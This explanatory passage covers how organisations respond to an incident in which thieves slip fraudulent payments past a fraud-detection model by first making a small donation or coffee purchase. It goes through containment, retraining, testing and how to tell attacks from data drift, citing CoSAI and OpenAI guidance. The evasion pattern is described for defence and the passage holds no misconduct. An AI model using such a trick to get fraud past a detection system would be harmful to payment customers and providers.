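The security team first contains the problem by adding a temporary rule that any large purchase soon after a small donation needs confirmation in the app. Then it searches older payments for the same pattern, because other victims may not have noticed. CoSAI considers this a distinctive part of recovering from an AI incident. The organisation has to find out which decisions the model got wrong, tell the people affected and monitor the model over time to confirm that it behaves normally again. OpenAI recommends judging the severity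 of an agent incident by what has changed, what remains active and whether other systems may be exposed, which works here too. The 12 payments cost $4,800, but the loss could be much larger if the method spreads.

The report now goes back to the data scientists for a lasting fix. They retrain the model on payments that follow a donation, a parking fee or a cup of coffee, but keep some other small purchases for testing only. If one payment in ten gets through after any of these purchases, the same rate as without them, the trick no longer helps, so the security team closes the case and removes the temporary rule. The remaining misses then count against the error budget again. If buying coffee first still helps a payment get through, the case stays open, even if the average error rate is at its lowest.

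Some reports that go first to the security team turn out to describe ordinary errors. A researcher might show that the model approves a fraudulent payment if the terminal's recent fraud count is slightly lower. No thief can change that number at will, so the security team passes the report to the data scientists, who may find that the model relies on it too heavily. Or the model may suddenly block thousands of payments to one seller, which looks like an attempt to overwhelm the investigators but is caused by the first day of ticket sales for a festival. The right response is then to update the model and apologise to the customers. CoSAI wants organisations to agree in advance on when to escalate a report, and to have contacts who can tell an attack from a change in the data.
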